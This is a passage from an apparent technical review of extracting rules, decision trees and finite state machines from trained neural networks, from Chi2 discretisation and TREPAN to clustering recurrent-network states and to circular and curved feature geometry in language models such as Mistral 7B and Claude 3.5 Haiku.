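In the example, 0.20 merges with 0.22, and 0.26, 0.60 and 0.64 merge with each other, all at a $\chi^2$ of 0. The $\chi^2$ between 0.24 and the interval below it is then 3, and the $\chi^2$ between 0.24 and the interval above it is 4. Any further merge would mix two classes, so the program stops at three intervals if no inconsistency is allowed.

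Liu and Setiono (1997), in *Feature Selection via Discretization*, also used Chi2 to remove irrelevant attributes from ordinary data tables. If all the values of an attribute merge into one interval, the attribute cannot help distinguish the classes. For the same reason, a hidden unit with only one interval does not appear in the rules.

Intervals on a hidden unit are easy to translate back into inputs. The logistic function always increases, so a unit's activity lies between $r_1$ and $r_2$ exactly when its weighted sum lies between two corresponding limits:

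$$\sigma^{-1}(r_1) \;\le\; \sum_i w_{ji}x_i \;<\; \sigma^{-1}(r_2)$$

With two inputs, this is a strip between parallel lines, which can run at any angle. Setiono and Liu found that such slanted boundaries greatly reduce the number of rules while maintaining the network's accuracy. The drawback is that each condition is again a weighted sum. Hruschka and Ebecken (1998), in *Rule Extraction from Neural Networks in Data Mining Applications*, used a related method to extract a diabetes rule with eight conditions. One condition requires 51.31 − 0.91 × (number of pregnancies) − 0.35 × (blood glucose) + 0.07 × (skin-fold measurement) − 0.56 × (age) to fall within one of two ranges. A doctor could calculate this but would struggle to explain it to a patient.

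### Why a distributed code produces many rules

When every unit's values fall into intervals, activation space divides into cells, one for each combination of intervals. With $k$ intervals on each of $h$ units, there are

$$k^h$$

cells. Three intervals on 4 units make 81 cells, and three intervals on 20 units make about 3.5 billion. Fortunately, no program has to list them all. NeuroLinear, in Huynh's description, writes one rule for each cell that contains at least one training example, so it never produces more rules than there are examples.

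The number of occupied cells depends on the hidden code. A local code that represents 20 things with 20 units occupies only 20 cells. At the other extreme, each of the 20 units could divide the inputs into three equally common intervals, independently of the other units. The chance that two examples share a cell would then be one in 3.5 billion. A training set of 1,000 examples has only 499,500 pairs, so almost certainly every example would have its own cell. The 1,000 resulting rules would just list the training set, and a new input would nearly always land in a cell with no rule.

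Real units are not independent, and neighbouring cells with the same class can share a rule. In the NeuroRule example, three rules covered five cells. But in a distributed code each unit groups the inputs differently, so each additional unit tends to split occupied cells. To counter this, Huynh changed the training to move the hidden vectors further apart.

Hruschka and Ebecken's diabetes rules show that this kind of extraction can fail badly. A network with eight hidden units classified 82.6% of its test cases correctly, but the rules extracted from its clustered activations classified only 41% correctly. Since 65% of the people in the data did not have diabetes, answering "no" every time would have done better. Hruschka and Ebecken attributed the rules' poor accuracy to the network's distributed code.

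Their clustering method was probably partly responsible for the poor results. It set boundaries using the mean and standard deviation of each unit's values, without checking where one class gave way to another. They also tried a decision tree, which does look for such places, on the hidden activations of a second network. Using one threshold on each of two units, the tree classified 76.3% of the cases correctly, close to that network's own 78%. The second network had three hidden units instead of eight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tree, but it suggests that short, fairly accurate rules can exist for hidden activations even where clustering them gives poor results.

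### Proving rules about the whole network

Another way to handle a distributed code is to extract rules without assigning symbols to the hidden units. In 1994, Thrun proposed such a method, validity interval analysis, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. Each rule sets a range for every input variable and assigns all points in the resulting box to the same class.

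To prove a rule, one assumes that some input in the box leads to a different class, which limits the possible outputs. The method then works forwards and backwards through the layers, narrowing each unit's range to the values compatible with the ranges in the neighbouring layer. If a range becomes empty, no such input exists, and the rule holds for every point in the box.

For example, a logistic unit whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 might have the weighted sum $4x_1 + 4x_2 - 6$. Its output counts as yes when its activity is above 0.5, which means $x_1 + x_2$ is more than 1.5. The proposed rule is that the output is yes whenever both inputs are at least 0.8. If the output were no, $x_1 + x_2$ could be at most 1.5, and since $x_1$ is at least 0.8, $x_2$ could be at most 0.7. But the rule requires $x_2$ to be at least 0.8, leaving no possible value for $x_2$, so the rule is proved. In larger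 layers, linear programming finds the highest and lowest value each unit can take under all the constraints at once.

To find rules, Thrun's program started from a single point and enlarged a box around it in small steps until the proof failed. It then picked a new random point outside all the existing boxes. In the example, the inputs with the answer yes form a triangle, and the largest box that fits inside it covers half its area. Two smaller triangles remain, and a box in each can cover half of what is left. Three boxes can therefore cover 75% of the triangle and seven can cover 87.5%, but no finite number can cover all of it.

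The same thing happened on a larger scale with a robot arm. Thrun trained a network with five hidden units to calculate the position of the arm's tip from its joint angles, and wanted rules for which settings would make the arm hit the table. Some rules were simple and general. One stated that the arm is safe whenever the second joint is at 90.5 degrees or less and the third at 27.3 degrees or less, which covers 17.1% of all settings. Further progress was expensive:

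| Number of rules | Share of joint settings covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Huynh attributes the large number of rules to the distributed hidden activations, which take many boxes to divide. In Thrun's own account, however, the rules are boxes in the input space, and the ranges of the hidden units are used only to prove that the rules hold. The number of rules rises because boxes fit poorly against a curved boundary between safe and unsafe settings. A network that computed the same function with perfectly clustered hidden activations would have the same boundary.

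The method accepts only rules it has proved, but it can miss correct ones. It analyses one layer of weights at a time, which leaves some ranges wider than necessary. Thrun also wrote that "neural networks are their own best description", and doubted that every network has an accurate and compact set of rules.

### Growing a tree from queries

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, a pedagogical method that ignores the inside of the network and builds a decision tree to imitate its answers. An ordinary tree-learning program has few training examples left near the bottom of the tree, but TREPAN can generate as many new inputs as it needs and use the network to classify them. It considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question in the tree.

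TREPAN extends the tree first where there is most to gain. For each possible place $n$ it calculates

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n)\times\big(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. If 40% of inputs reach one place and the tree is right about 90% of them, the score is 0.04. A place that only 10% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05 and comes first. Each question can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which would otherwise require several separate questions. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions.

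| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Accuracy of a tree learned from the data alone (C4.5) | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those C4.5 learned directly from the data, and on the protein-coding task they averaged 10 questions instead of 155. Tree size no longer depends on how many cells the hidden code occupies, and the method works on any classifier.

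But fidelity on test examples is an average, so it doesn't prove that the tree matches the network on every input. Because the promoter task has only two classes, we can calculate from the table that the tree repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes. Someone who used the tree to look for faults in the network would miss most of them. TREPAN also draws each attribute's value separately when it makes up inputs, subject only to the constraints from earlier questions, so some of its queries may combine values that never occur together in real data.

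The tree also doesn't explain how the network arrives at its answers. Queries on the four exclusive-or inputs would produce the same tree for networks A and B, although the two networks group those inputs differently. Changes to the weights that leave the function intact don't affect the queries. The tree is therefore more stable than rules based on hidden clusters, but it also contains no information about the hidden code.

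### Rule extraction from deep networks

When a network has several hidden layers, a decompositional method has to repeat the substitution for each one. DeepRED (2016) does this with decision trees that describe each layer in terms of the one before it. *Bern2Edge* (2026) describes ECLAIRE (2021) as a more scalable method that still produces readable rules. *Bern2Edge* itself uses networks that learn their own activation functions, and derives possible rules from the shapes of those functions. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that layer-by-layer methods typically handle only very small networks, because the search grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

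Their comparison also shows that a large rule set may reflect the method rather than the network. On a task that involves separating gamma rays from other particles using ten measurements, ECLAIRE produced an average of 392 rules. CGXplain, a 2023 method based on linear programming, produced 7.4, and Geng and colleagues' method, NeuroLogic, produced 6. The two smaller sets also had higher fidelity, about 91% compared with 87%.

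NeuroLogic reduces the work by using a single hidden layer and returning to on-off units. For each class, it looks for units whose activity is usually above some threshold for that class and below it for the others. It scores each threshold by adding the share of the class's examples above it to the share of all other examples below it, so a perfect unit scores 2 and a useless one scores 1. It then treats the best units as on or off, turns each on-off pattern found in the data into a rule, and shortens the rules with a decision tree.

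Geng and colleagues applied this to a transformer with 66 million weights that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. They obtained 114 rules, most with four or five conditions, using 15 units per class from the last of its six layers. The rules classified 80.58% of the tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the transformer, though the two may misclassify different tweets. In the first layer, 240 rules classified only 38.92% correctly, and the average unit score was 1.1, compared with 1.8 in the last layer. Describing this network's units as on or off is evidently reasonable only near its output, where the classes are almost separated.

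These rules still refer to hidden units. To relate them to the text, Geng and colleagues masked words in the tweets and recorded which ones made a rule stop applying. In the last layer, the main rule for sadness depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression", and on their position in the sentence. Using the resulting cues to detect sad tweets gave an F1 score of 0.50, compared with 0.30 for a standard list of emotion words. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. Geng and colleagues say the whole field still lacks a general way to translate hidden units into readable properties of the input.

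## Extracting state machines from recurrent networks by clustering states

The rules in the previous section need a fixed list of inputs, such as a person's age and salary. A recurrent network reads a sequence of any length, one symbol at a time, and feeds its hidden activities back into the hidden layer along with the next symbol. In the simplest kind, the Elman network, the hidden vector at step $t$ is

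$$\mathbf{h}_t = \tanh(W\mathbf{x}_t + U\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b})$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ encodes the current symbol, $W$ holds the input weights, $U$ holds the weights from the hidden layer back to itself, and $\mathbf{b}$ holds the biases. The past affects later outputs only through $\mathbf{h}_t$, so the hidden vector is the network's state.

A finite state machine works the same way, except that it has only finitely many states. Some of them are accepting states, and the machine accepts a string if it finishes in one. To turn a network into such a machine, we have to assume that its hidden vectors form clusters and that all vectors in a cluster would lead to the same outputs, however the sequence continues. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, call this the clustering hypothesis.

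The usual test cases are the Tomita languages, seven sets of binary strings that date from 1982. Tomita 4 contains every string without three 0s in a row. Its smallest machine has four states:

| State | What the machine has read | Accepts? | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing yet, or a 1 last | yes | B | A |
| B | one 0 since the last 1 | yes | C | A |
| C | two 0s since the last 1 | yes | D | A |
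| D | 000 at some point | no | D | D |

### From hidden vectors to a machine

In 1993, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, trained small networks on four of these languages and on a simple vending machine. Their networks used a separate set of recurrent weights for each input symbol. The one for Tomita 4 had four hidden units and learned from 100 random strings of up to 15 symbols. Plots of its hidden vectors showed clusters forming during training, and each new symbol made the network jump from one cluster to another. Zeng and colleagues extracted a machine in four steps:

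1. Run the network on many strings and record the hidden vector after every symbol.
2. Group the vectors with k-means, which places $k$ centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest one. A large $k$, such as 20, gave the most reliable results.
3. Treat each cluster as a state. To find where it leads on a 0, set the hidden units to the cluster's centre, feed in a 0, and see which centre is nearest to the result. Do the same for a 1.
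4. Minimise the machine by merging states that no continuation can tell apart.

The resulting machines were equivalent to the correct ones. But step 3 tests only the centre of each cluster, and two vectors in the same cluster can go to different clusters on the same symbol. Suppose k-means puts the vectors for B and C in one cluster. Both states accept, and both return to A on a 1, but on a 0 the vectors for B stay in the merged cluster while those for C move to D.

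A k-means method tested in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) resolves the conflict by majority vote. On each input symbol, a cluster leads to the cluster that most of its vectors move to. In random strings, B occurs about twice as often as C, so the vote sends the merged cluster back to itself on a 0. The machine then never reaches D and accepts every string, including 000.

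Huynh instead splits any cluster whose vectors go to different clusters on the same symbol or produce different outputs, then works out the transitions again. In this example, splitting restores the four correct states, but it can produce far more states than necessary. With ordinary training, Huynh's method found an average of 18 states for Tomita 4 over 100 runs, and 116 for a language that needs only seven. The numbers varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 24 and 92. Huynh cites an earlier study in which the machines for a single small grammar of English-like sentences had from 6 to 190 states.

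These counts probably overstate the complexity of what the networks learned, because Huynh's procedure has no final minimisation step to remove duplicate states. Huynh also obtained much smaller machines with the same procedure by training the networks differently.

### Errors over long strings

Zeng and colleagues trained recurrent networks on strings of up to 15 symbols and then tested them on strings of up to 50. In 14 of 15 networks that had learned their training strings, the clusters of states began to merge as the strings got longer and eventually became indistinguishable.

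Such a failure can arise when small deviations grow from step to step. Suppose a hidden vector is 0.01 away from the centre of its cluster. If each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1, it grows to 0.04 after 15 steps and would reach 1.17 after 50, more than the whole range of a logistic unit. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, the deviation fades, and even a new error of 0.01 at every step never adds up to more than 0.1. Training on short strings may not distinguish these two cases.

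Rounding the hidden activities to on or off after training did not solve the problem. In one network, it reduced accuracy on the training strings from 100% to 85%, because the activities did not cluster around those two values.

A machine extracted from short strings can therefore be more accurate than its network. Muškardin and colleagues report that Wang, Zhang and colleagues found in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) that extracted rules classified longer sequences better than the networks did. A likely reason is that a machine returns to an exact state after every symbol, so errors can't build up. This helps someone who wants to know the language but makes the machine less useful for predicting the network's mistakes.

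Not all networks drift. In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn trained networks that, given enough examples, correctly recognised strings of any length. The networks that Merrill and Tsilivis trained on strings of 100 symbols remained perfectly accurate on longer ones. Muškardin and colleagues found that clusters stayed equally clear over 100 to 200 symbols if the network stayed accurate.

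### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen (1994) argued that a network may have no finite set of states, and that clustering will produce one anyway. One of Kolen's examples is a system whose state is a number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the number and keeps only the fractional part. The output is A if the number is below one third, B if it is between one third and two thirds, and C if it is higher.

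The starting value 0.30 gives the outputs A, B, A, B, C, B, and 0.31 gives A, B, A, B, C, C. The distance between the two numbers doubles at each step, from 0.01 to 0.32 after five steps. However narrow the clusters are, some points in the same cluster will eventually give different outputs. The extracted machine's transitions then seem random, although the system is deterministic.

A recurrent network can also move nearly identical states far apart. Kolen described one with three tanh units and started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. By step 17 some points gave one output and some the other, and by step 50 they had spread across the whole range the network can reach.

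Kolen also argued that the extracted machine depends on how the observer divides the space. For example, suppose an observer checks a white dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals, writing "r" when the dot is on the right and "l" when it is on the left. Each turn produces a run of r's and then a run of l's of almost the same length. Describing the records from many wheels turning at different speeds requires a grammar that matches the lengths of the two runs, which no finite state machine can do for runs of unlimited length. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, describing the same wheels requires a still more powerful grammar, because it has to match three lengths.

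This is a good argument against treating a successful extraction as proof that a network works like a finite state machine. It is weak evidence of how often extraction misleads in practice, because Kolen constructed the three-unit network as an example, and it receives no input and has not learned any task. Kolen also accepted that the objection matters less to an engineer who uses the network only to find a machine and then discards it.

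### A test on 1,350 networks

Muškardin and colleagues tested the clustering hypothesis on 59 regular languages, the languages that a finite state machine can recognise. They knew the smallest correct machine for each language, which had at most 12 states. They trained Elman networks with tanh or ReLU units, LSTMs and GRUs. The last two are recurrent networks with extra units that control how much of the old state to keep. They analysed the 1,350 networks, out of 1,416, that were at least 80% accurate.

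For each network they recorded about 10,000 hidden vectors, together with the state that the correct machine would be in at the same moment. They then measured how mixed each cluster $c$ was:

$$\text{ambiguity}(c) = -\sum_{q} p_q \log_{n} p_q$$

Here $p_q$ is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to state $q$, and $n$ is the number of states in the correct machine. The result is 0 if all the vectors belong to one state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the states. A cluster with 20 vectors from state B of Tomita 4 and 10 from state C has an ambiguity of 0.46.

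The researchers first gave the correct states to two linear classifiers. One of them, logistic regression, separated the states perfectly in 1,235 networks (91%), and the other, linear discriminant analysis, did so in 1,003 (74%). The hidden vectors for different states therefore usually occupy separate regions. Clustering methods have to find those regions without being told the states, and the results depended heavily on the settings:

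| Method and setting | Average number of clusters | Average ambiguity, weighted by cluster size | Networks clustered perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, one cluster per true state | 8.5 | 0.395 | 4% |
| k-means, four per true state | 33 | 0.068 | 32% |
| k-means, eight per true state | 67 | 0.018 | 58% |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.25 | 210 | 0.290 | 14% |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 99 | 0.050 | 47% |
| Mean shift, half the default window | 37 | 0.073 | 28% |
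| Mean shift, one eighth of the default window | 391 | 0.005 | 99% |

DBSCAN joins points that have enough neighbours within a given radius, and mean shift finds peaks in the density of points, using a window of a given size. In some networks, mean shift found more than 1,400 clusters in a sample of about 2,500 vectors. A cluster that contains a single vector can't be ambiguous, so the 99% in the last row is less impressive than it looks.

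The k-means rows are more informative. With exactly one cluster per state, k-means almost always fails to separate the states, even though a linear classifier usually can separate the same vectors. A state's region may contain several clusters, or stretch far enough that k-means cuts across its boundary. Muškardin and colleagues also built networks by hand that follow a given machine exactly, and the hidden vectors of these networks form one cluster per transition rather than one per state. Such a network for Tomita 4 would have eight clusters, including three for state A, because a 1 can lead to A from A, B or C and the hidden vector still encodes the previous state.

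These extra clusters make the first version of the machine larger but not wrong. When the clustering was perfect, the extracted machines had more states than necessary, and minimising them gave the correct machines. A large number of clusters is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned something complicated.

The hidden vectors of GRUs were the easiest to cluster and those of ReLU networks the hardest, perhaps because ReLU activities have no upper limit, whereas tanh activities tend to collect near −1 and 1. Clusters also became less ambiguous during training as the networks became more accurate.

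Muškardin and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis holds in most of the cases they examined, but that no clustering method works well unless its settings are chosen carefully. With eight clusters per state, k-means had an average ambiguity of 0.018, but in the worst network it was 0.67. They therefore advise against relying on clustering alone where safety is at stake. They also set the number of k-means clusters to multiples of the true number of states, which someone studying an unfamiliar network would not know.

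An earlier study, *Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019), had a more mixed result with labelled states. According to Muškardin and colleagues, it found linear functions that decode a machine's state from the hidden vector, but sometimes had to group several states together. A machine built from such groups may not have a definite next state for every symbol.

### Languages without a finite list of states

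All these tests use languages for which a correct finite machine exists. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, sets out the theorem that identifies them, due to Myhill and Nerode. Two strings $w$ and $v$ are equivalent for a language $L$ if every continuation $z$ gives them the same result:

$$w \equiv v \iff \big(\text{for all } z:\; wz\in L \iff vz\in L\big)$$

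In Tomita 4, the string 10 is equivalent to 110 but not to 100, because adding a 0 makes 100 unacceptable but leaves 10 acceptable. A language is regular exactly when this equivalence relation divides all strings into a finite number of groups, and each group is one state of the smallest machine. The language in which some number of a's must be followed by the same number of b's is not regular. After three a's, only three b's will complete the string, and after four a's, only four will, so every number of a's needs its own state.

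Natural language allows one clause inside another, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) places it beyond the regular languages. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learned to predict non-regular languages and generalised in ways that no finite state machine can. Clustering the states of such a network can only approximate its behaviour. Even when a finite machine generated the data, a network that predicts the next symbol may need to track graded probabilities, which can take too many values to list as a few states.

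Every network on a real computer stores its activities with limited precision, so it has a finite number of states. This fact is not very useful, because a hundred units with 32 bits each have about $10^{963}$ possible states.

An approximate machine may still be informative. Huynh describes an experiment in which Schellhammer and colleagues trained a recurrent network on text from a primary-school reader and clustered its hidden vectors into between 6 and 22 states. More states made the machine more accurate but harder to understand. With 18 states, it was as accurate as a model that predicts each word from the two before it, and far easier to follow. But the network had only two hidden units, so the result may not extend to larger networks. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extracted machines from another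 network trained on language prediction, using a method that does not depend on the network's weights or wiring.

### Asking the network instead of clustering

The definition of equivalent strings suggests grouping strings by how the network classifies their continuations, rather than by distance in activation space. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) does this by adapting L\*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L\* tests whether particular strings belong to the language, proposes a machine, and then requests a counterexample, meaning a string on which the machine is wrong.

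For Tomita 4, L\* might begin with the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so the first proposal is a one-state machine that accepts everything. Suppose the counterexample is 000. L\* then looks for continuations that explain the difference and fills in a table of the network's answers:

| String so far | Add nothing | Add 0 | Add 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | yes |
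| 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 00 | yes | no | no |
| 000 | no | no | no |

The four rows differ, so there are four states, and they are A, B, C and D. Nobody had to choose a number of clusters. According to Merrill and Tsilivis, the method recovered accurate machines for all seven Tomita languages. Its weak point is the search for counterexamples, which Weiss and colleagues had to approximate because there is no direct way to get one from a network.

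Merrill and Tsilivis developed a method that needs no counterexamples. It starts by building a tree with a state for every prefix of the sample strings, and labels each state by whether the network accepts or rejects that prefix. It then merges two states if they have the same label and the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors is above a threshold, usually 0.99. The original tree covers only the sample, but merging creates loops that allow the machine to handle new strings. Finally, the method minimises the machine.

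The threshold makes sense if training has pushed every tanh unit close to −1 or 1. With 100 units, two such vectors that differ in one unit have a cosine of 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 merges only vectors that match in every unit. A looser threshold can merge vectors that should stay separate. For Tomita 2, the language of strings that repeat the same two-symbol pair, a threshold of 0.5 gave a machine that accepted only the empty string.

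Merrill and Tsilivis compared state merging with k-means, which used 20 clusters and majority votes, on networks that had learned their languages perfectly. Both methods found the correct machines for Tomita 1 to 6. The researchers count three states for Tomita 4 because they leave out D. Tomita 7 contains strings of up to four alternating blocks of the two symbols, in a fixed order. State merging was 99.6% accurate on it and found the exact machine in three of five runs, while k-means produced a one-state machine that was 57% accurate, about as good as guessing. The majority vote could have caused this by removing a rare transition, as in the Tomita 4 example, but the researchers did not trace the reason.

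Merrill and Tsilivis also found that training a network for longer made extraction easier, even after its accuracy had reached 100%. For Tomita 6, a network trained for 20 passes through the data needed far fewer sample strings than one trained for two. Longer training also tended to reduce the number of states before minimisation for the first six languages. They suggest that the weights keep growing and push the tanh units closer to −1 and 1, so different vectors for the same state gradually come together. If this is right, two networks with identical test scores can differ in how well their hidden vectors cluster because one trained for longer.

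### Checking that a network and a machine agree

None of these methods guarantees that the machine matches the network on every string. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that no program can always decide whether the two match when the network is a recurrent ReLU network that assigns probabilities to strings.

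Their proof uses networks that simulate arbitrary computer programs. One hidden unit stays at 0 until the program stops. While it is 0, the network gives a string of $n$ a's the probability $1/2^{n+1}$, and so does a machine with one state. The network and the machine therefore agree on every string exactly when the program runs forever. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether a program ever stops, so no general procedure can determine whether the network and the machine agree on every string.

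Such networks need unlimited numerical precision, and easier versions of the question can be answered. For strings up to a certain length, a program can decide whether the two models agree, but it takes exponential time in the worst case. Another version is to decide whether the two models' probabilities for a string ever differ by more than a fixed amount $c$. If each model's probabilities add up to 1, one can list strings until the rest have a total probability below $c$ in both models. The two probabilities of any unlisted string then can't differ by more than $c$, so only the listed strings need comparing. With a limit on length, this second version is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems), even for networks that store each number with very few bits.

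These results are again about the worst case, and the small networks trained on Tomita languages may be much easier to check. But testing a million strings without finding a disagreement does not prove that there is none.

### Transformers and language models

At each position, a transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens rather than relying on a single hidden vector passed from one step to the next, so a researcher first has to decide what counts as its state. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a 2024 method that treats the transformer as a black box, approximates its step-by-step behaviour with a continuous-state machine, and then converts that machine into a finite state machine.

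The same paper cites a result that makes extraction harder to interpret. A transformer can simulate a finite state machine on $N$ symbols with a number of layers that grows only like $\log N$. It can work out where each pair of symbols would lead from every possible starting state, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on, so that eight symbols take three rounds. A transformer that works this way gives the right answers without going through the machine's states in order. Writing out intermediate steps changes this, because each step becomes part of the next input. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies how transformers track states in that setting.

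Some transformers cannot match every finite machine. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) cites a proof by Angluin and colleagues that transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, a subset of the regular ones, when each position attends to just one earlier position and the model has no extra information about positions. The star-free languages include Tomita 4 but not Tomita 5, which requires an even number of each symbol.

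*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes describing language models with weighted automata, which assign a number to each string instead of accepting or rejecting it. Researchers can combine such automata systematically and, under suitable conditions, recover them from samples with mathematical guarantees. In Marzouk's definition, the state is a vector $\mathbf{q}$ of $n$ numbers. Reading a symbol $s$ multiplies the state by a matrix $A_s$, and the string's value is the dot product of the final $\mathbf{q}$ with a fixed vector $\boldsymbol\beta$.

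This avoids forcing graded probabilities into clusters. But as in a linear network, adjusting $A_s$ and $\boldsymbol\beta$ can offset any invertible mixing of the numbers in the state, so the entries of these matrices are no easier to interpret individually.

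## Why hidden activations form many clusters with unclear boundaries

Whether hidden activations form compact, separate clusters depends partly on what the network represents. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define features that can occupy several dimensions and ask whether each one splits into simpler parts. Some features consist of alternatives that never occur together, such as dog breeds. Clustering is a natural description only for this kind, with one cluster for each alternative. Other features combine parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, and need only one direction for each part. A third kind, which they call irreducible, does not split in either way under any rotation of the axes.

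### Independent features multiply the clusters

As with the coloured shapes in the first section, a code can be readable and still produce too many clusters to list. If $n$ yes-or-no features vary independently, their combinations can form up to $2^n$ clusters. Twenty features can therefore form more than a million clusters, although twenty directions are enough to describe them all.

The clusters can also be hard to find even when every feature is easy to read. Suppose a layer represents 100 such features, each along its own direction, with a value of 0 or 1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 on one direction reads that feature correctly 99.4% of the time. But a clustering method that doesn't know the directions has to work from distances, which add up the noise from all 100. Two points with the same combination of features have an average squared distance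 of

$$100 \times 2 \times 0.2^2 = 8$$

If the points differ in one feature, the average squared distance is 9. Squared distances vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so their ranges in the two cases overlap heavily. This may be one reason Muškardin and colleagues could usually separate a recurrent network's states with a linear classifier when k-means failed.

A clustering method with fewer clusters than there are combinations of features has to ignore some features. For example, three binary features give eight combinations, which lie at the corners of a cube. K-means with two clusters can divide these corners equally well by any one of the three features, and the random starting centres determine which one.

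### Quantities that vary smoothly

Some quantities have no gaps at which to separate clusters. Suppose the activations for a quantity lie evenly around a circle, and k-means cuts the circle into $k$ equal arcs. The share of the variance that remains inside the clusters is

$$1-\left(\frac{\sin(\pi/k)}{\pi/k}\right)^2$$

If hidden activations are spread evenly around a circle, we can cluster them by cutting the circle into equal arcs. The mean squared error from replacing each point with its cluster's mean is then 59% of the total variance for two clusters, 19% for four, 5% for eight and 1.3% for sixteen. The error falls smoothly as the number of clusters grows, so it doesn't identify a correct number. Rotating all the boundaries by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so their positions are arbitrary too.

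Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind in language models. They grouped similar directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. GPT-2 also has circles but correctly answered only 8 of the questions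 about days and 10 of those about months, so finding such a shape does not show that a model can calculate with it.

The weekday circle also shows how clusters can depend on the choice of inputs. The activations for the plain names of the days gather at seven separate places, and any reasonable method would find seven clusters. But when Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the activations moved towards Sunday and Tuesday. The space between the clusters therefore has a meaning, but the plain names produce no activations there. The researchers found few other interpretable features of this kind, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

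*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains. The researchers averaged the hidden vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Moving the activation along the curve, within those six dimensions, changed whether the model predicted a line break.

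Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. On a straight line, either the vectors for high counts would be very long or neighbouring counts would be too close to distinguish. Giving each count its own direction would use 150 dimensions and make the code less robust to noise. A curve with many bends keeps nearby counts similar and distant ones distinguishable while using few dimensions.

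A learned dictionary divided this curve into ten overlapping features. One was active for counts of about 35 to 55 characters, the next for about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. At most counts, two features were active, and their relative strengths showed where the count fell between them. The ten features are convenient labels, but the curve has no breaks where the labels change. Even individual counts overlap. Classifiers trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of five characters.

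Bending a curve into few dimensions also makes distances misleading. Suppose a layer encodes an angle $\theta$ as

$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta)$$

Points a quarter of a turn apart are then 2.45 apart in activation space, while points half a turn apart are only 2 apart. Gurnee and colleagues measured a similar rebound in Claude, where the similarity of two counts' vectors falls below zero and then becomes positive again as the difference between the counts grows. A method that compares distant points directly could judge two counts to be alike even though the counts between them are quite different.

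A model can make a precise decision using hidden codes that do not form clusters. In Claude's late layers, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word vary along separate sets of directions. Researchers took the average vectors for 15 values of each quantity and added them in every pairing, giving 225 combinations. A single flat boundary separates the combinations where the word fits on the line from those where it does not. Clustering would replace this boundary with a long list of cases.

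### Probabilities as positions

The graded probabilities that a network may have to track when it predicts symbols are another smooth quantity. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied hidden Markov models, machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each state. If the row vector $\eta$ lists these probabilities, the list after symbol $x$ is

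$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

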